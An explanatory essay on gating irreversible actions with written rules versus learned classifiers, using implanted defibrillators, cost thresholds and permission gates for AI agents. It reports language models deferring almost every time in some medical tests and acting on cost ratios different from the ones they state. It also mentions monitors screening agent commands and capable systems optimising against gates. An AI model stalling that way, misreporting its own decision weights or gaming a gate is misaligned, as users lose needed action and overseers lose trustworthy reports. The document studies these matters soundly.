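# Hand-written rules versus learned judgment for triggering irreversible actions

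## Written rules, learned classifiers and the errors each can make

Automatic systems that shock hearts, fire weapons, block payments or delete databases each contain a gate, a mechanism that decides whether a particular action goes ahead. The simplest gate is a written rule, a condition that people set on named quantities, such as "heart rate above 200 for 12 seconds". The main alternative is a learned classifier, a model fitted to past cases that gives each new case a score or a yes-or-no answer. A person who did not build the gate can usually read a written rule and dispute it. A classifier may be right more often, but the reasons for its answers lie in a large set of fitted numbers. The choice matters most when an action is irreversible, meaning that nobody can reasonably undo its main effects afterwards.

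### One gate built two ways

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) sits under the skin of the upper chest and monitors the heartbeat of someone at high risk of sudden cardiac death. If the lower chambers of the heart fall into a fast, uncoordinated rhythm, the device can end it with an electric shock, and without that shock the patient rarely survives. The device delivers the shock without waiting for anyone's approval. Unneeded shocks also harm patients. *Machine learning-derived cycle length variability metrics predict spontaneously terminating ventricular tachycardia* cites evidence that shocks lower quality of life, occasionally set off new rhythm disturbances and are associated with higher mortality.

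*Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific* (Zanker, Schuster and colleagues, 2016) describes one manufacturer's written rule for implanted defibrillators. The device measures each interval between heartbeats and labels it fast or slow against a programmed threshold. Once 8 of the last 10 intervals are fast, a timer starts. It resets if fewer than 6 of the last 10 are fast. If the timer runs out and the latest interval is still fast, the device begins treatment, either by delivering a burst of rapid pacing or by charging for a shock. One setting from a large trial has a threshold of 200 beats a minute and a 12-second timer.

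Further tests can lead the device to withhold treatment. A rate that climbs gradually suggests exercise. Irregular beats suggest atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the upper chambers that the device should not treat. A beat whose shape matches a stored template of the patient's normal beat suggests that the fast rhythm did not start in the lower chambers. In the fastest zone, according to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, devices from Boston Scientific and Medtronic typically skip such tests and treat on rate alone. Every quantity in these rules is named and has a set value, and cardiologists do change the values. For example, *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy* describes devices that treat when 30 of the last 40 intervals correspond to a rate above 200 beats a minute, which takes about nine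 seconds.

A classifier can make the same decision. *TinyML Design Contest for Life-Threatening Ventricular Arrhythmia Detection* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest that used more than 38,000 five-second recordings from inside the hearts of 90 people. Cardiologists had labelled the recordings by rhythm. The organisers held back the recordings of 14 people for the final test, so that no patient appeared in both training and testing. Of the 40 best teams, 36 used convolutional neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples which signal shapes go with which label. The winning network was tiny and ran on an $11 circuit board, and its team did not have to write down what a dangerous rhythm looks like.

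The third-placed team used a much simpler method, counting the peaks in each recording and calling the rhythm dangerous if the count exceeded 9.215. This method and a similar entry got only about half of the recordings of supraventricular tachycardia right, while the most accurate network got 92%. Supraventricular tachycardia is a fast rhythm that starts above the lower chambers and does not need a shock. Harmless and dangerous rhythms overlap in rate, so a rule about rate cannot separate them, and the network had evidently picked up something else in the signal. This result favours learning, but it does not compare learning with the rules in actual ICDs, because the peak count did not test onset, regularity or beat shape.

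The peak-count entry is also hard to class as written or learned, because a computer search over the training data chose the number 9.215, yet anyone can read the resulting rule. The two kinds of gate differ more in whether people can state the condition in quantities they understand than in where the numbers come from. In practice, devices still use written rules to decide when to shock. Jia and colleagues described the industry's detection methods as simple rules that had not changed for decades. In their review, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cardiac Implantable Electronic Devices*, Antoun, Alkhayer and colleagues (2025) found that AI was used mainly to filter alerts and predict events, and that self-adjusting therapy was still exploratory.

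### Degrees of irreversibility

Nobody can undo a shock, but most actions are less clear-cut. Sunstein (2010) observes in *Irreversibility* that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time only runs forward, so the word can apply to nearly everything. The useful questions for designing a gate are what it would take to undo an action, how long that remains possible, and who has the power to do it.

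Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, turn these questions into five classes for the actions of AI agents, meaning language models that operate software tools:

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Nothing, since nothing outside changed | Act freely |
| R1 | Writing back a recorded earlier state | Act, then notify |
| R2 | A further action of known, bounded cost | Ask, or draw on an agreed budget |
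| R3 | Another person, an outside process or effort without a known limit | Ask each time |
| R4 | No recovery is possible | Never act without a person's authorisation |

In this scheme, an agent can restore an earlier state exactly only if that state exists in full somewhere, the agent already has the authority to write it back, and no outsider has seen or acted on the changed state. Deleting a public message fails the last condition because its readers still know what it said.

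An undo command can also cause damage. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, restoring a file from a complete earlier copy always erased any later edits by a colleague. The circumstances matter as much as the command. Reopening a closed browser tab restored an unsaved plain-text draft in the tested versions of Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Assigning a tool to a class also takes judgement. When one of the two authors reviewed 148 tools with AI assistance, the ratings matched the draft labels for only 75 and were more severe for nearly all the rest. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (2026) replaces fixed classes with a budget. If an agent has no assured way to reverse an action within an acceptable cost, it can refer the decision to a person.

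Declining to act can be as irreversible as acting. When an implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) withholds a needed shock, the result is as permanent as when it delivers a needless one, so a policy of not acting when in doubt still allows irreversible errors.

### The forms a gate takes

*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives an example of a written rule for AI agents. It defines a gate as a function that takes the name of the proposed operation, its details and the current state of a database, and returns "allow" or "reject". The same inputs always give the same output.

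With a classifier, people usually set only the threshold by hand. A network might give each heart rhythm a score between 0 and 1, and the designers might set the device to shock above 0.9. Anyone can tell that raising the threshold will mean fewer shocks, but the reason a particular rhythm scores 0.93 remains obscure, and nearly all of the decision lies in the scoring. The shape test in Boston Scientific's ICDs also compares a score with a threshold, normally 94%, but its score is the percentage match with a stored beat. A cardiologist can lay the two beats side by side and see why the match was poor. A policy document that lists thresholds on a network's score may look like a set of written rules even though most of the decision depends on how the network produces that score.

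A model-read rule is a rule in ordinary language that a language model applies to each case. Some permission systems for AI agents already use such rules. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) contrasts this design, which places the rules in the model's instructions, with one that keeps them as executable code. Everyone can read the instruction "do not delete customer data without approval", but the model determines in each case what counts as customer data and what counts as approval.

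Hybrid gates divide the decision between written rules and a learned classifier. Handschuh and colleagues list several ways to do this: the model proposes a decision and the rules make the final one, the rules decide the cases they can and pass the rest on, or several sources judge the case and the gate applies the strictest verdict. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing* (2026), fixed rules screen an agent's commands in about a tenth of a millisecond, and a small language model trained on 273 labelled examples then checks most of those that pass. Heart monitors that only send alerts also apply rules first, but use learned filters to remove false detections. *A Large, Real‐World Cohort Analysis of Arrhythmia Detection and Therapeutic Interventions* reports that these filters removed 88% of false detections of fast rhythms and 97% of false pauses while keeping over 99% of true events.

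How a hybrid system connects its rules and its learned model determines which errors it can correct. A second stage that can only discard detections cannot recover an event that the first stage missed. *AgentTrust* (2026) added a language model to check every agent action that its rules had not blocked. The combination let through fewer dangerous actions than the rules alone, but it also blocked more harmless ones.

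### Wrongful actions and missed actions

A wrongful action is one the system should not have taken, and a missed action is one it should have taken but didn't. Counting the two together can mislead. In *Implementation of Machine Learning to Improve Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Detection Algorithms*, Newell, Callaway and colleagues (2024) fitted two statistical classifiers to 54 recorded ICD treatments. On the recordings closest to the moment of treatment, one classifier's only errors were two missed treatments, and the other's were three unneeded ones. Newell and colleagues regard a missed treatment as the more dangerous error, so the classifier with fewer errors was not clearly better for deciding when to treat. With so few cases, the ranking by error count could also easily change.

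The everyday terms "false alarm" and "miss" cause trouble here, because their meaning depends on what the gate does when it flags a case.

| | Gate that sets off an action (an ICD) | Gate that blocks an action (a check on a database agent) |
|---|---|---|
| A flag means | Act | Stop |
| False alarm | Wrongful action: a needless shock | Missed action: a legitimate change does not happen |
| Miss | Missed action: no shock for a dying patient | Wrongful action: the agent deletes the wrong records |

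A low false-alarm rate therefore indicates few needless shocks but does not measure wrongful deletions. An ICD contains both kinds of gate. Its rate rule triggers treatment, and its tests for harmless rhythms block it, so a false alarm from one of those tests leaves a dangerous rhythm untreated. A gate that breaks down can also cause either error. The gates in *Reason Less, Verify More* let an operation proceed if their own code fails, which avoids new missed actions but risks wrongful ones.

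Both definitions also depend on a standard for when the action "should" happen, which people can disagree about. Some dangerous heart rhythms stop by themselves within seconds. A shock for one of those is correct if judged by the type of rhythm, but needless if judged by what would have happened without it. Two studies of the same device could report different error rates just because they used different standards.

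### Base rates and precision

A gate's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all cases in which the action is called for. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) illustrates this with a medical test for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. The test detects 99% of people who have the disease and wrongly flags 1% of those who do not.

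Suppose a million people take the test. A hundred are ill, and the test flags 99 of them. Of the 999,900 who are well, it flags 9,999. That makes 10,098 flags, of which 99 are right, a precision of just under 1%. In general, for a base rate *p*, a detection rate *d* and a rate *f* of wrongly flagging other cases, as *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) sets out,

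$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)\,f}$$

Raising the detection rate *d* from 99% to 100% hardly improves precision, because it adds only one correct flag. Cutting the false-positive rate *f* from 1% to 0.1% raises precision to 9%, and cutting it to 0.01% raises precision to about 50%. The arithmetic is the same for a gate that blocks actions, with *p* as the share of proposed actions that should not go ahead.

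Axelsson studied how to detect break-ins on computer networks. In a small network with a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders, even a detector that caught every intrusion could wrongly flag only about one harmless record in 100,000 if two-thirds of its alarms were to be real. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most learned detectors still had false alarm rates near one in 100. With Axelsson's figures, that rate produces some 500 false alarms for each true one. This may be tolerable if an analyst only has to glance at each alarm, but it is ruinous if an alarm triggers something permanent.

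The formula applies to written rules as much as to classifiers. An ICD avoids the worst effects of a low base rate because nearly all heartbeats are clearly slow, and the rate test discards them at almost no risk. True cases are far more common among the fast episodes that remain. Because precision depends on the base rate, a figure measured on one collection of cases does not carry over to another with a different base rate. In the recordings that Newell and colleagues used, 42 of the 54 treatments had been appropriate, a base rate of 78%, which is far higher than the rate among all the heartbeats a device monitors.

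### Legible, auditable and predictable

People often praise written rules as "transparent", a word that can refer to three separate properties. A gate is legible if a person who did not build it can read and check it. It is auditable if an outsider can establish afterwards what it did and on what basis. *The Need for Standardized Explainability* (2020) describes this as the ability to answer an auditor's specific questions, such as whether the model has bugs or complies with a given law. A gate is predictable if a person can tell in advance what it will do in a particular case.

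A classifier can be audited even if people cannot understand how it reaches its decisions. The European Union's expert group on AI, quoted in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (2022), accepted that some models' outputs cannot be explained and proposed making those models traceable by recording the training data, the labelling, the algorithm and the decisions. Handschuh and colleagues store every answer from a language model with its date, prompt and inputs, so that an auditor can replay the run. Records alone do not guarantee that a system can be audited. *The Khipu Problem* (2026) describes institutions whose extensive logs can be interpreted by later reviewers only with the help of the operators' memory.

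A rule can be readable line by line and still surprise the people who set it, because of how the lines combine. Evertz, Trucco and colleagues (2013), in *Inappropriate ICD Shocks*, report on a 40-year-old woman whose implanted defibrillator (ICD) was set to monitor, but not treat, heart rates from 120 to 183 beats a minute. Her heart briefly raced into the shock zone and then slowed into the monitoring zone. The device needed five normal intervals to cancel the shock, and it did not count intervals in the monitoring zone as normal. She therefore received six shocks within six minutes, until the device had used up its programmed treatments. The doctors could reconstruct the sequence from the device's stored recordings, and the manufacturer changed how its newer devices handle the monitoring zone.

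A system can also be predictable without being legible. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) describes a case in which an observer can foresee from a robot's first five steps how it will finish its task, but learns little about the model behind its behaviour. Similarly, someone who has used a classifier for years may be able to predict its decisions while knowing little about how it reaches them.

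### The kinds of evidence

Theory can show what follows from given error rates and costs, as Axelsson's arithmetic does, but someone still has to measure the rates. Testing both gates on the same recorded cases is cheap and gives a fair comparison on those cases, but the recordings may leave out other kinds of case. All 54 of Newell's recordings came from occasions when an ICD had already given treatment, so they could not include a rhythm that the device wrongly ignored. Randomised trials avoid this problem by assigning people to different gates and following what happens to them. They provide the best evidence on cause and effect, though each trial covers only a few settings.

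Training experiments on AI models compare written and learned ways of scoring a model's work. They bear only indirectly on irreversible actions, but they show what happens when a capable system optimises against a gate. In tests of permission gates, experimenters stage tasks for AI agents and know which actions are harmful, but they also choose the mix of cases. Operating records contain the real mix in enormous numbers, but they never show whether a blocked payment would have turned out to be fraud. Accident investigators reconstruct in detail how a gate, its settings and its operators failed together, but they cannot tell how often that happens, since nobody investigates the uneventful days. Audits and court cases provide evidence on whether anyone reads the legible rules and gets the bad ones changed.

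## How sure to be before acting: error costs and the value of waiting

No gate is right every time, so designers have to decide how likely it must be that an action is called for before it goes ahead. The answer depends on how bad each kind of error would be. Let *W* be the loss from a wrongful action and *M* the loss from a missed one, in the same unit, such as money or injuries, and let *p* be the probability that the action is called for. Correct decisions count as zero loss.

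### The threshold for acting

Acting is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*W*. Holding back is a mistake with probability *p*, so its expected cost is *pM*. Acting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*W* is less than *pM*, which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{W}{W+M}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold for acting is 50%. If a wrongful action is ten times as bad as a missed one, the threshold is about 91%, and at a hundred times it is 99%. If a missed action is ten times as bad as a wrongful one, it is about 9%. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) points out that the threshold depends only on the ratio between the harms of the two errors. The designers of an ICD can therefore set it without putting a price on a life, but they have to judge how many needless shocks would be as bad as one death.

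The ratio can differ from case to case. In Elkan's example, a bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent card payment and earns 2% of the amount if it approves a genuine one. Refusing a fraudulent payment is worth 20 dollars to the bank, and refusing a genuine one costs it 20 dollars because the refusal annoys the customer. With these figures, the bank should approve a 10-dollar payment if it is at least 60% likely to be genuine, but a 1,000-dollar payment only if it is at least 96% likely. A gate with a single threshold will be too strict with small payments or too lax with large ones.

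High thresholds are also harder to reach than they look, because several small doubts add up. *Great Listeners, Poor Decision-Makers* (2026) considers a voice assistant that is 95% sure someone was speaking to it, 95% sure who was speaking and 95% sure what the person said. If these doubts are independent, the chance that all three judgments are right is about 86%. By the formula above, that justifies acting only if a wrongful action is at most about six times as bad as a missed one.

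### Calibrated probabilities

The formula assumes that the gate's estimates of *p* are calibrated, meaning that they match how often true cases occur. For example, about 10 in 100 of the cases scored at 10% should turn out to be true. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, also describe a weaker standard, which requires only that the average estimate match the overall rate. The strongest standard requires the estimates to be right for every combination of patient characteristics, which they consider unattainable.

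A model can rank cases well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models that estimate ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. On data from two million British patients, the two ranked people by risk almost equally well, but one was well calibrated and the other overestimated risk. At the usual treatment threshold of 20%, the calibrated model selected 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and the other selected 206.

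Most written rules give no probability. A rule such as "heart rate above 200 for 12 seconds" produces the same result at a rate of 201 as at 260. Its designers can measure how often the rule was right when it fired, but that average doesn't show how often it was right in borderline cases, which are the ones that matter for setting the threshold.

A neural network's output between 0 and 1 need not be a probability. Flexible models trained on too little data tend to give estimates that are too extreme. A change in the base rate also disrupts calibration. Suppose designers train a classifier on equal numbers of true and false cases, and it scores a new case at 90%. If only 1% of cases in actual use are true, Elkan's correction formula reduces that 90% to about 8%, assuming nothing else about the cases has changed.

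Language models have similar trouble judging their own chances. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had a model estimate its chance of solving each of 87 open mathematical problems and then try them. Its average estimate was 62%, but it solved only 10%, though it tended to give higher estimates to the problems it went on to solve. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found overconfidence on hard tests and underconfidence on easy ones, so lowering every estimate by the same amount would not fix the problem. The most accurate of the 15 models in *ConfidenceBench* (2026) was not the best calibrated.

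Designers can partly get around poor calibration by choosing the threshold from past cases. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested models on written descriptions of patients who might need emergency care. The models ranked the patients well, but most gave poorly calibrated probabilities. For each model, Yamin and colleagues found the threshold that would have given the lowest total cost on cases that doctors had already reviewed. The method works as long as the ranking stays good and the link between scores and outcomes is stable.

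It works less well when a wrongful action is extremely harmful, because the threshold is then set so high that errors are rare and hard to count. Even if one action in 1,000 were wrongful, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no errors in 3,000 actions. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) raises a related problem with AI agents, which can take some actions with such low probability that standard calibration measures miss them.

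### Passing the case on

A gate can also refer a case to someone else instead of answering yes or no. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out when a pattern-recognition system should do this, an approach now known as the reject option. If an error carries a loss of 1 and a referral a loss of *c*, the system should refer any case where its chance of error is greater than *c*. With *c* at 0.2, as in the example in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), it answers yes when the probability that yes is correct is above 80%, answers no when that probability is below 20%, and refers everything in between.

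The same reasoning works when the two errors have different costs. Suppose a wrong action costs *W* = 100, a missed one costs *M* = 40, and a referral costs 5 and always leads to the right decision. The gate should then act when the probability that action is warranted is above 95%, hold back when it is below 12.5%, and refer the rest. *CATWAY* (2026) derives thresholds of this kind for robots that can carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse it.

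*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates contain errors. The demand on a person's attention also matters. In a model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent can search for missing information itself or ask a person, which incurs a fee. The agent asks at once when the fee is low, after three failed searches when it is 8, and after six when it is 60.

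### The value of waiting

A decision-maker can also wait for more information instead of deciding at once. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied this option through choices about the natural environment, and the economist Claude Henry published the same idea that year. Suppose a planner must decide whether to develop a piece of wild land before anyone knows how valuable it will be if left alone. The planner can preserve the land now and still develop it later, but not the reverse.

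In *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, Fisher (1997) compares two planners over two periods. The first ignores the chance to learn and picks the choice with the higher average future benefit. The second waits, finds out what the benefits are, and then picks the better choice. On average, the second planner does at least as well in the later period, and the difference is the option value of waiting. This value depends on the planner learning something by waiting and still being able to use it.

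A worked example shows the size of the effect for a gate. Suppose *p* is 0.5, *W* is 100 and *M* is 40. Since *p* is below the threshold of 100/140, or about 71%, the action should not go ahead on present evidence. The average loss would be 50 from acting and 20 from never acting. Now suppose a second signal is coming that is right 90% of the time, whether or not the action is called for.

The signal is equally likely to be yes or no. A yes raises *p* to 90%, which is above the threshold, so the action goes ahead with an expected loss of 10% of 100, or 10. A no lowers *p* to 10%, so the gate blocks the action, with an expected loss of 10% of 40, or 4. The average is 7, plus the loss from the delay.

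| Choice | Expected cost if delay costs 5 | Expected cost if delay costs 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 50 | 50 |
| Never act | 20 | 20 |
| Wait for the signal, then decide | 12 | 22 |

Ignoring the cost of delay, waiting saves 20 − 7 = 13, which is the option value. Waiting is therefore best if delay costs less than 13, and never acting is best if it costs more. If the gate had acted before the signal arrived, the signal would have been worthless because nobody could have reversed the action.

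The best choice also depends on the starting probability. If delay costs 5, waiting is best when *p* is between about 33% and 90%. If delay costs 15, the range narrows to about 54% to 80%, and it disappears when delay costs more than about 23. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives a similar pair of thresholds for doctors, who should withhold treatment below the lower one, treat above the upper one and order a test in between.

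In *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove that the worse a wrongful action would be, the more checking it deserves, but only up to a point. They studied AI agents that rely on stored facts, such as a customer's address, that may be out of date. In the example above, if *W* rises beyond 360, even a yes from the second signal does not justify acting. The signal can no longer change the decision, so the gate should block the action without consulting it. With a perfect signal, checking can remain worthwhile however large *W* becomes, provided the check is not too burdensome.

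Wang and colleagues also built a gate that runs a check only when the result might change what the agent does. In a simulated test, it spent 34% less on checking than a fixed policy with the same information, and neither approved a harmful action.

### When doing nothing is also permanent

The wilderness example favours waiting because leaving the land alone keeps both choices open. Many gates lack that advantage, as when an ICD withholds a shock from a stopped heart. An air-defence system that holds its fire may have only seconds before an incoming missile hits. If a bank's fraud check does nothing, an instant payment goes through and the money may be gone for good, unless the bank has legal power to delay the payment.

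Now suppose a missed shock is four times as bad as a needless one, so that *M* is 400 and *W* is still 100. The threshold falls to 20%. With *p* at 0.5, the average loss is 200 from holding back and 50 from acting, so "when in doubt, do nothing" is four times as bad as acting. Waiting for the 90% accurate signal would cut the average loss to 25 if the patient could safely wait. But if the delay makes one in five needed shocks come too late, the average loss from waiting is 61, and it is better to act at once. Waiting and acting at once are equally good when the delay makes about 14% of needed shocks come too late.

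Some medical procedures already reflect this reasoning. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues note that protocols for strokes, sepsis and acute heart problems are deliberately designed to allow false alarms so that fewer emergencies are missed. The 12-second timer in an ICD involves a similar trade-off. It gives a brief episode time to end by itself but delays treatment for a patient whose episode will not stop.

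Referring a case to someone else has the same weakness if nobody is available in time. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tested four language models on medical diagnosis tasks and allowed them to defer. In some settings, models deferred almost every time. That would be reasonable in a clinic with a doctor at hand, but an unattended device that did the same would almost never act.

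### Where extra accuracy pays off

Replacing a written rule with a more accurate classifier has much the same effect as adding a second signal, since it is useful only where it changes decisions. With *W* at 100 and *M* at 40, the 90% accurate signal has the following value before the cost of delay:

| Probability before the signal | Value of the signal |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0 |
| 30% | 3.8 |
| 50% | 13 |
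| 71% (the threshold) | 22.9 |
| 90% | 5.4 |
| 99% | 0 |

A simple rule can therefore handle the clear cases with little or no loss, and a classifier is most useful for cases near the threshold. Average accuracy can be misleading for the same reason. If the threshold is 71%, a classifier that correctly raises its estimate from 90% to 99% on thousands of cases changes none of the decisions.

Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, compare gates by net benefit, which is the number of correct actions minus *W*/*M* times the number of wrongful ones. Suppose that over 1,000 cases one gate takes 80 correct actions and 5 wrongful ones, while a more cautious gate takes 70 and 3. If the two errors are equally bad, the first gate scores higher, 75 to 67. If a wrongful action is nine times as bad as a missed one, the cautious gate scores higher, 43 to 35, so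 choosing between the gates requires settling on a ratio.

### The cost ratio in a fixed rule

Every threshold for acting implies a ratio between the harm of failing to act and the harm of acting unnecessarily, even if nobody chose that ratio. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He is treating a missed cancer as four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy.

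A written rule implies a ratio in the same way. Suppose that 30% of the heart episodes that only just meet an ICD's rule are dangerous. Whoever set the rule has in effect treated a missed shock as a little over twice as bad as a needless one. Among patients for whom only 10% of such borderline episodes are dangerous, the same rule implies that a missed shock is nine times as bad. People therefore need data on borderline cases, as well as the rule's wording, to work out the ratio.

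Classifiers have the same problem when designers leave the threshold at its default. In scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, the default is 50%, which treats both errors as equally bad. The library's guide, *Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, warns that this is "most likely not optimal".

It can be hard to predict how a language model will weigh one kind of error against another. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues re-examined an earlier test of ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, which had caught only 48% of emergencies while sending about 10% of other patients to hospital unnecessarily. Other models caught 94% to 100%, with false-alarm rates of 12% to 28%. When told that missing an emergency was five or ten times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the model that reportedly powered the service caught about 50% more emergencies, with no increase in unnecessary referrals.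 The researchers could not test the service itself, and the weighting implied by its decisions did not fully explain its poor results.

A model may not act on the ratio it reports. In the diagnosis tests by Yamin, Tang and colleagues, the ratios that models reported accounted for 24% to 60% of their decisions, while ratios estimated from their behaviour accounted for 61% to 82%. Stating the desired ratio in the instructions usually moved decisions in the right direction, though sometimes too far or not far enough, and it sometimes moved them the wrong way.

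Smaller models can have trouble even with the basic calculation. *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) gave six small models the costs of both errors and had them state a probability and choose an action. When the models answered without working through the problem first, between a quarter and half of their choices contradicted their stated probabilities. Those probabilities also shifted when the models saw the costs, although the evidence had not changed. Further training greatly reduced both problems.

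A model that reads a rule containing a cost ratio may therefore still not apply that ratio. Designers can instead ask the model only for a probability, without mentioning costs, and have ordinary code compare it with *W*/(*W* + *M*). People can then read and change the cost ratio directly, although the decision still depends on how well calibrated the model's probability is.

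## Theoretical arguments for and against written rules

The cost calculation works for any gate that supplies a probability, so it doesn't determine whether people should write the condition for acting or fit it to data. Lawyers, statisticians and computer scientists have argued about that choice, but usually for other decisions, such as court rulings, loans and parole.

### Deciding in advance

Legal scholars call "do not drive faster than 90 kilometres an hour" a rule and "do not drive at an unsafe speed" a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court decides what a standard required afterwards, when it judges what speed was unsafe on that road on that day. A rule takes more effort to write, because someone has to work out the right answer ahead of time,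 but less effort to apply.

Rules therefore suit frequent, uniform cases. Suppose a rule costs $50,000 to research and write and $1 per case to apply, while judging each case afresh costs $101. The rule pays for itself after 500 cases. An ICD applies its rule to every heartbeat of every patient who has the device, so the cost of writing the rule is trivial per decision. When cases are rare and varied, judging each one afresh is cheaper, because a rule would need a separate clause for each kind of case and many of those clauses would never be used. One broad clause costs less to write, but it will wrongly include some cases and wrongly exclude others.

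Rare and varied cases don't favour a classifier either, because its content also comes from work done in advance, on training data that will hold few examples of each rare kind. Kaplow separates how detailed a law is from when it gets its content, and on that division a classifier is a very detailed rule. A model-read rule is closest to a standard, because the language model decides what "customer data" means only when a case comes up. Kaplow's argument thus supports written rules for common cases and judgment on the spot, by a person or a language model, for unusual ones.

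Irreversibility weakens the case for standards. After a crash, a court can decide what counted as unsafe and award damages, but no ruling can call back a launched missile. Someone has to decide what the standard requires before the action, which is feasible for a database agent that can wait an hour but not for a device with seconds to act.

### The price of readability

Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a readable gate need not be less accurate, at least for structured data, which means tables whose columns already have a meaning, such as age or number of arrests. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The gains were bigger when people could interpret the results, because they then corrected the data and dropped false assumptions.

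Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and that draws on more than 130 factors. A list of three rules predicted arrests in Broward County, Florida, about as well as COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. Longer questionnaires are also more likely to contain errors. If clerks enter 1% of answers wrongly, about 73% of forms with 130 answers will contain at least one error.

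This example is better evidence for readable rules than for hand-written ones. An algorithm found the three rules by searching for the list with the lowest total of error rate plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, for instance, the list gains a rule only if that rule cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Human experts designed COMPAS, a long, secret formula that Rudin thinks people could interpret if its owner published it.

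In *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019) explain why a short, accurate rule might exist. They define the Rashomon set as all models that perform almost as well as the best one on the training data. The larger this set, the more likely it is to contain a simple model. Suppose a complex family has 100,000 models, 1% of them good, and a simple family consists of 526 models drawn from it at random. The chance that the simple family contains no good model is about 0.99 to the power of 526, or half a percent.

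Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are not, in practice, a random sample of complex ones. No one can check directly that a simple model will do well on future cases before finding it, but they offer an indirect sign. On 38 datasets, they ran five standard methods, ranging from logistic regression to large collections of decision trees, and estimated how many good models each dataset allowed. Where good models were most plentiful, the five methods scored within about 5% of one another. A designer can therefore try several methods and, if all do about equally well, expect a search for a readable model to succeed. For a gate on irreversible actions, though, a 5% gap could be far too large to ignore.

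*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen et al., 2023) explains why simple models often do well on data about people. Chance strongly affects whether someone falls ill or commits a crime, so identical records can have different outcomes. If a model is wrong on 10% of cases and 20% of the labels are flipped at random, its measured error rises to 26% and the variance of its errors roughly doubles, from 0.09 to 0.19. Higher variance makes it easier for a complex model to fit chance patterns in its training sample. An analyst who tests on held-back cases will notice the poor results and switch to a simpler family of models, in which a larger share perform close to the best.

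The same noise limits how accurate any model can be. If the best available model is wrong a quarter of the time, a simple rule may match it, but neither may ever reach the 99% confidence required for an action with that threshold.

Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin on structured data. *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) compared models across 55 datasets. Three inspectable models averaged 82.8% to 82.9% accuracy and the best opaque model averaged 83.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. If the gap is real, the inspectable models would make nearly 5,000 more errors per million decisions. These models are also less legible than written rules, because a person can see how much weight each past case carried in a prediction but has no rule to read.

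Older readable methods seem to give up some accuracy. *XNNTab* (2025) presents an interpretable neural network that came close to opaque models and beat established interpretable ones on nearly every dataset. Readable models can also require more computing. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to produce very compact models took significantly longer to train.

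The argument is weakest for images, free text and raw signals. A person cannot write a meaningful condition about a single pixel, and Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision. In the heart-rhythm contest, the best network recognised harmless fast rhythms far more reliably than a count of peaks did. Engineers can turn a raw signal into named quantities, as ICD makers do with rate and regularity, but a rule cannot use anything those quantities leave out.

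### What checking and testing can establish

A clear advantage of a rule with few inputs is that a person or a program can check every possible case. If an ICD looks for 8 fast intervals among the last 10, there are only 1,024 possible patterns of fast and slow intervals, and a computer can check them all in an instant. For a signal of 1,000 measurements with 256 possible values each, the number of possible signals has more than 2,400 digits, so designers of a classifier for such signals mostly have to test it on a sample.

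Even a perfect result on a sample says less than it seems to. If a gate takes a wrongful action with probability *r* in each independent trial, the chance of seeing none in *n* trials is

$$(1-r)^n$$

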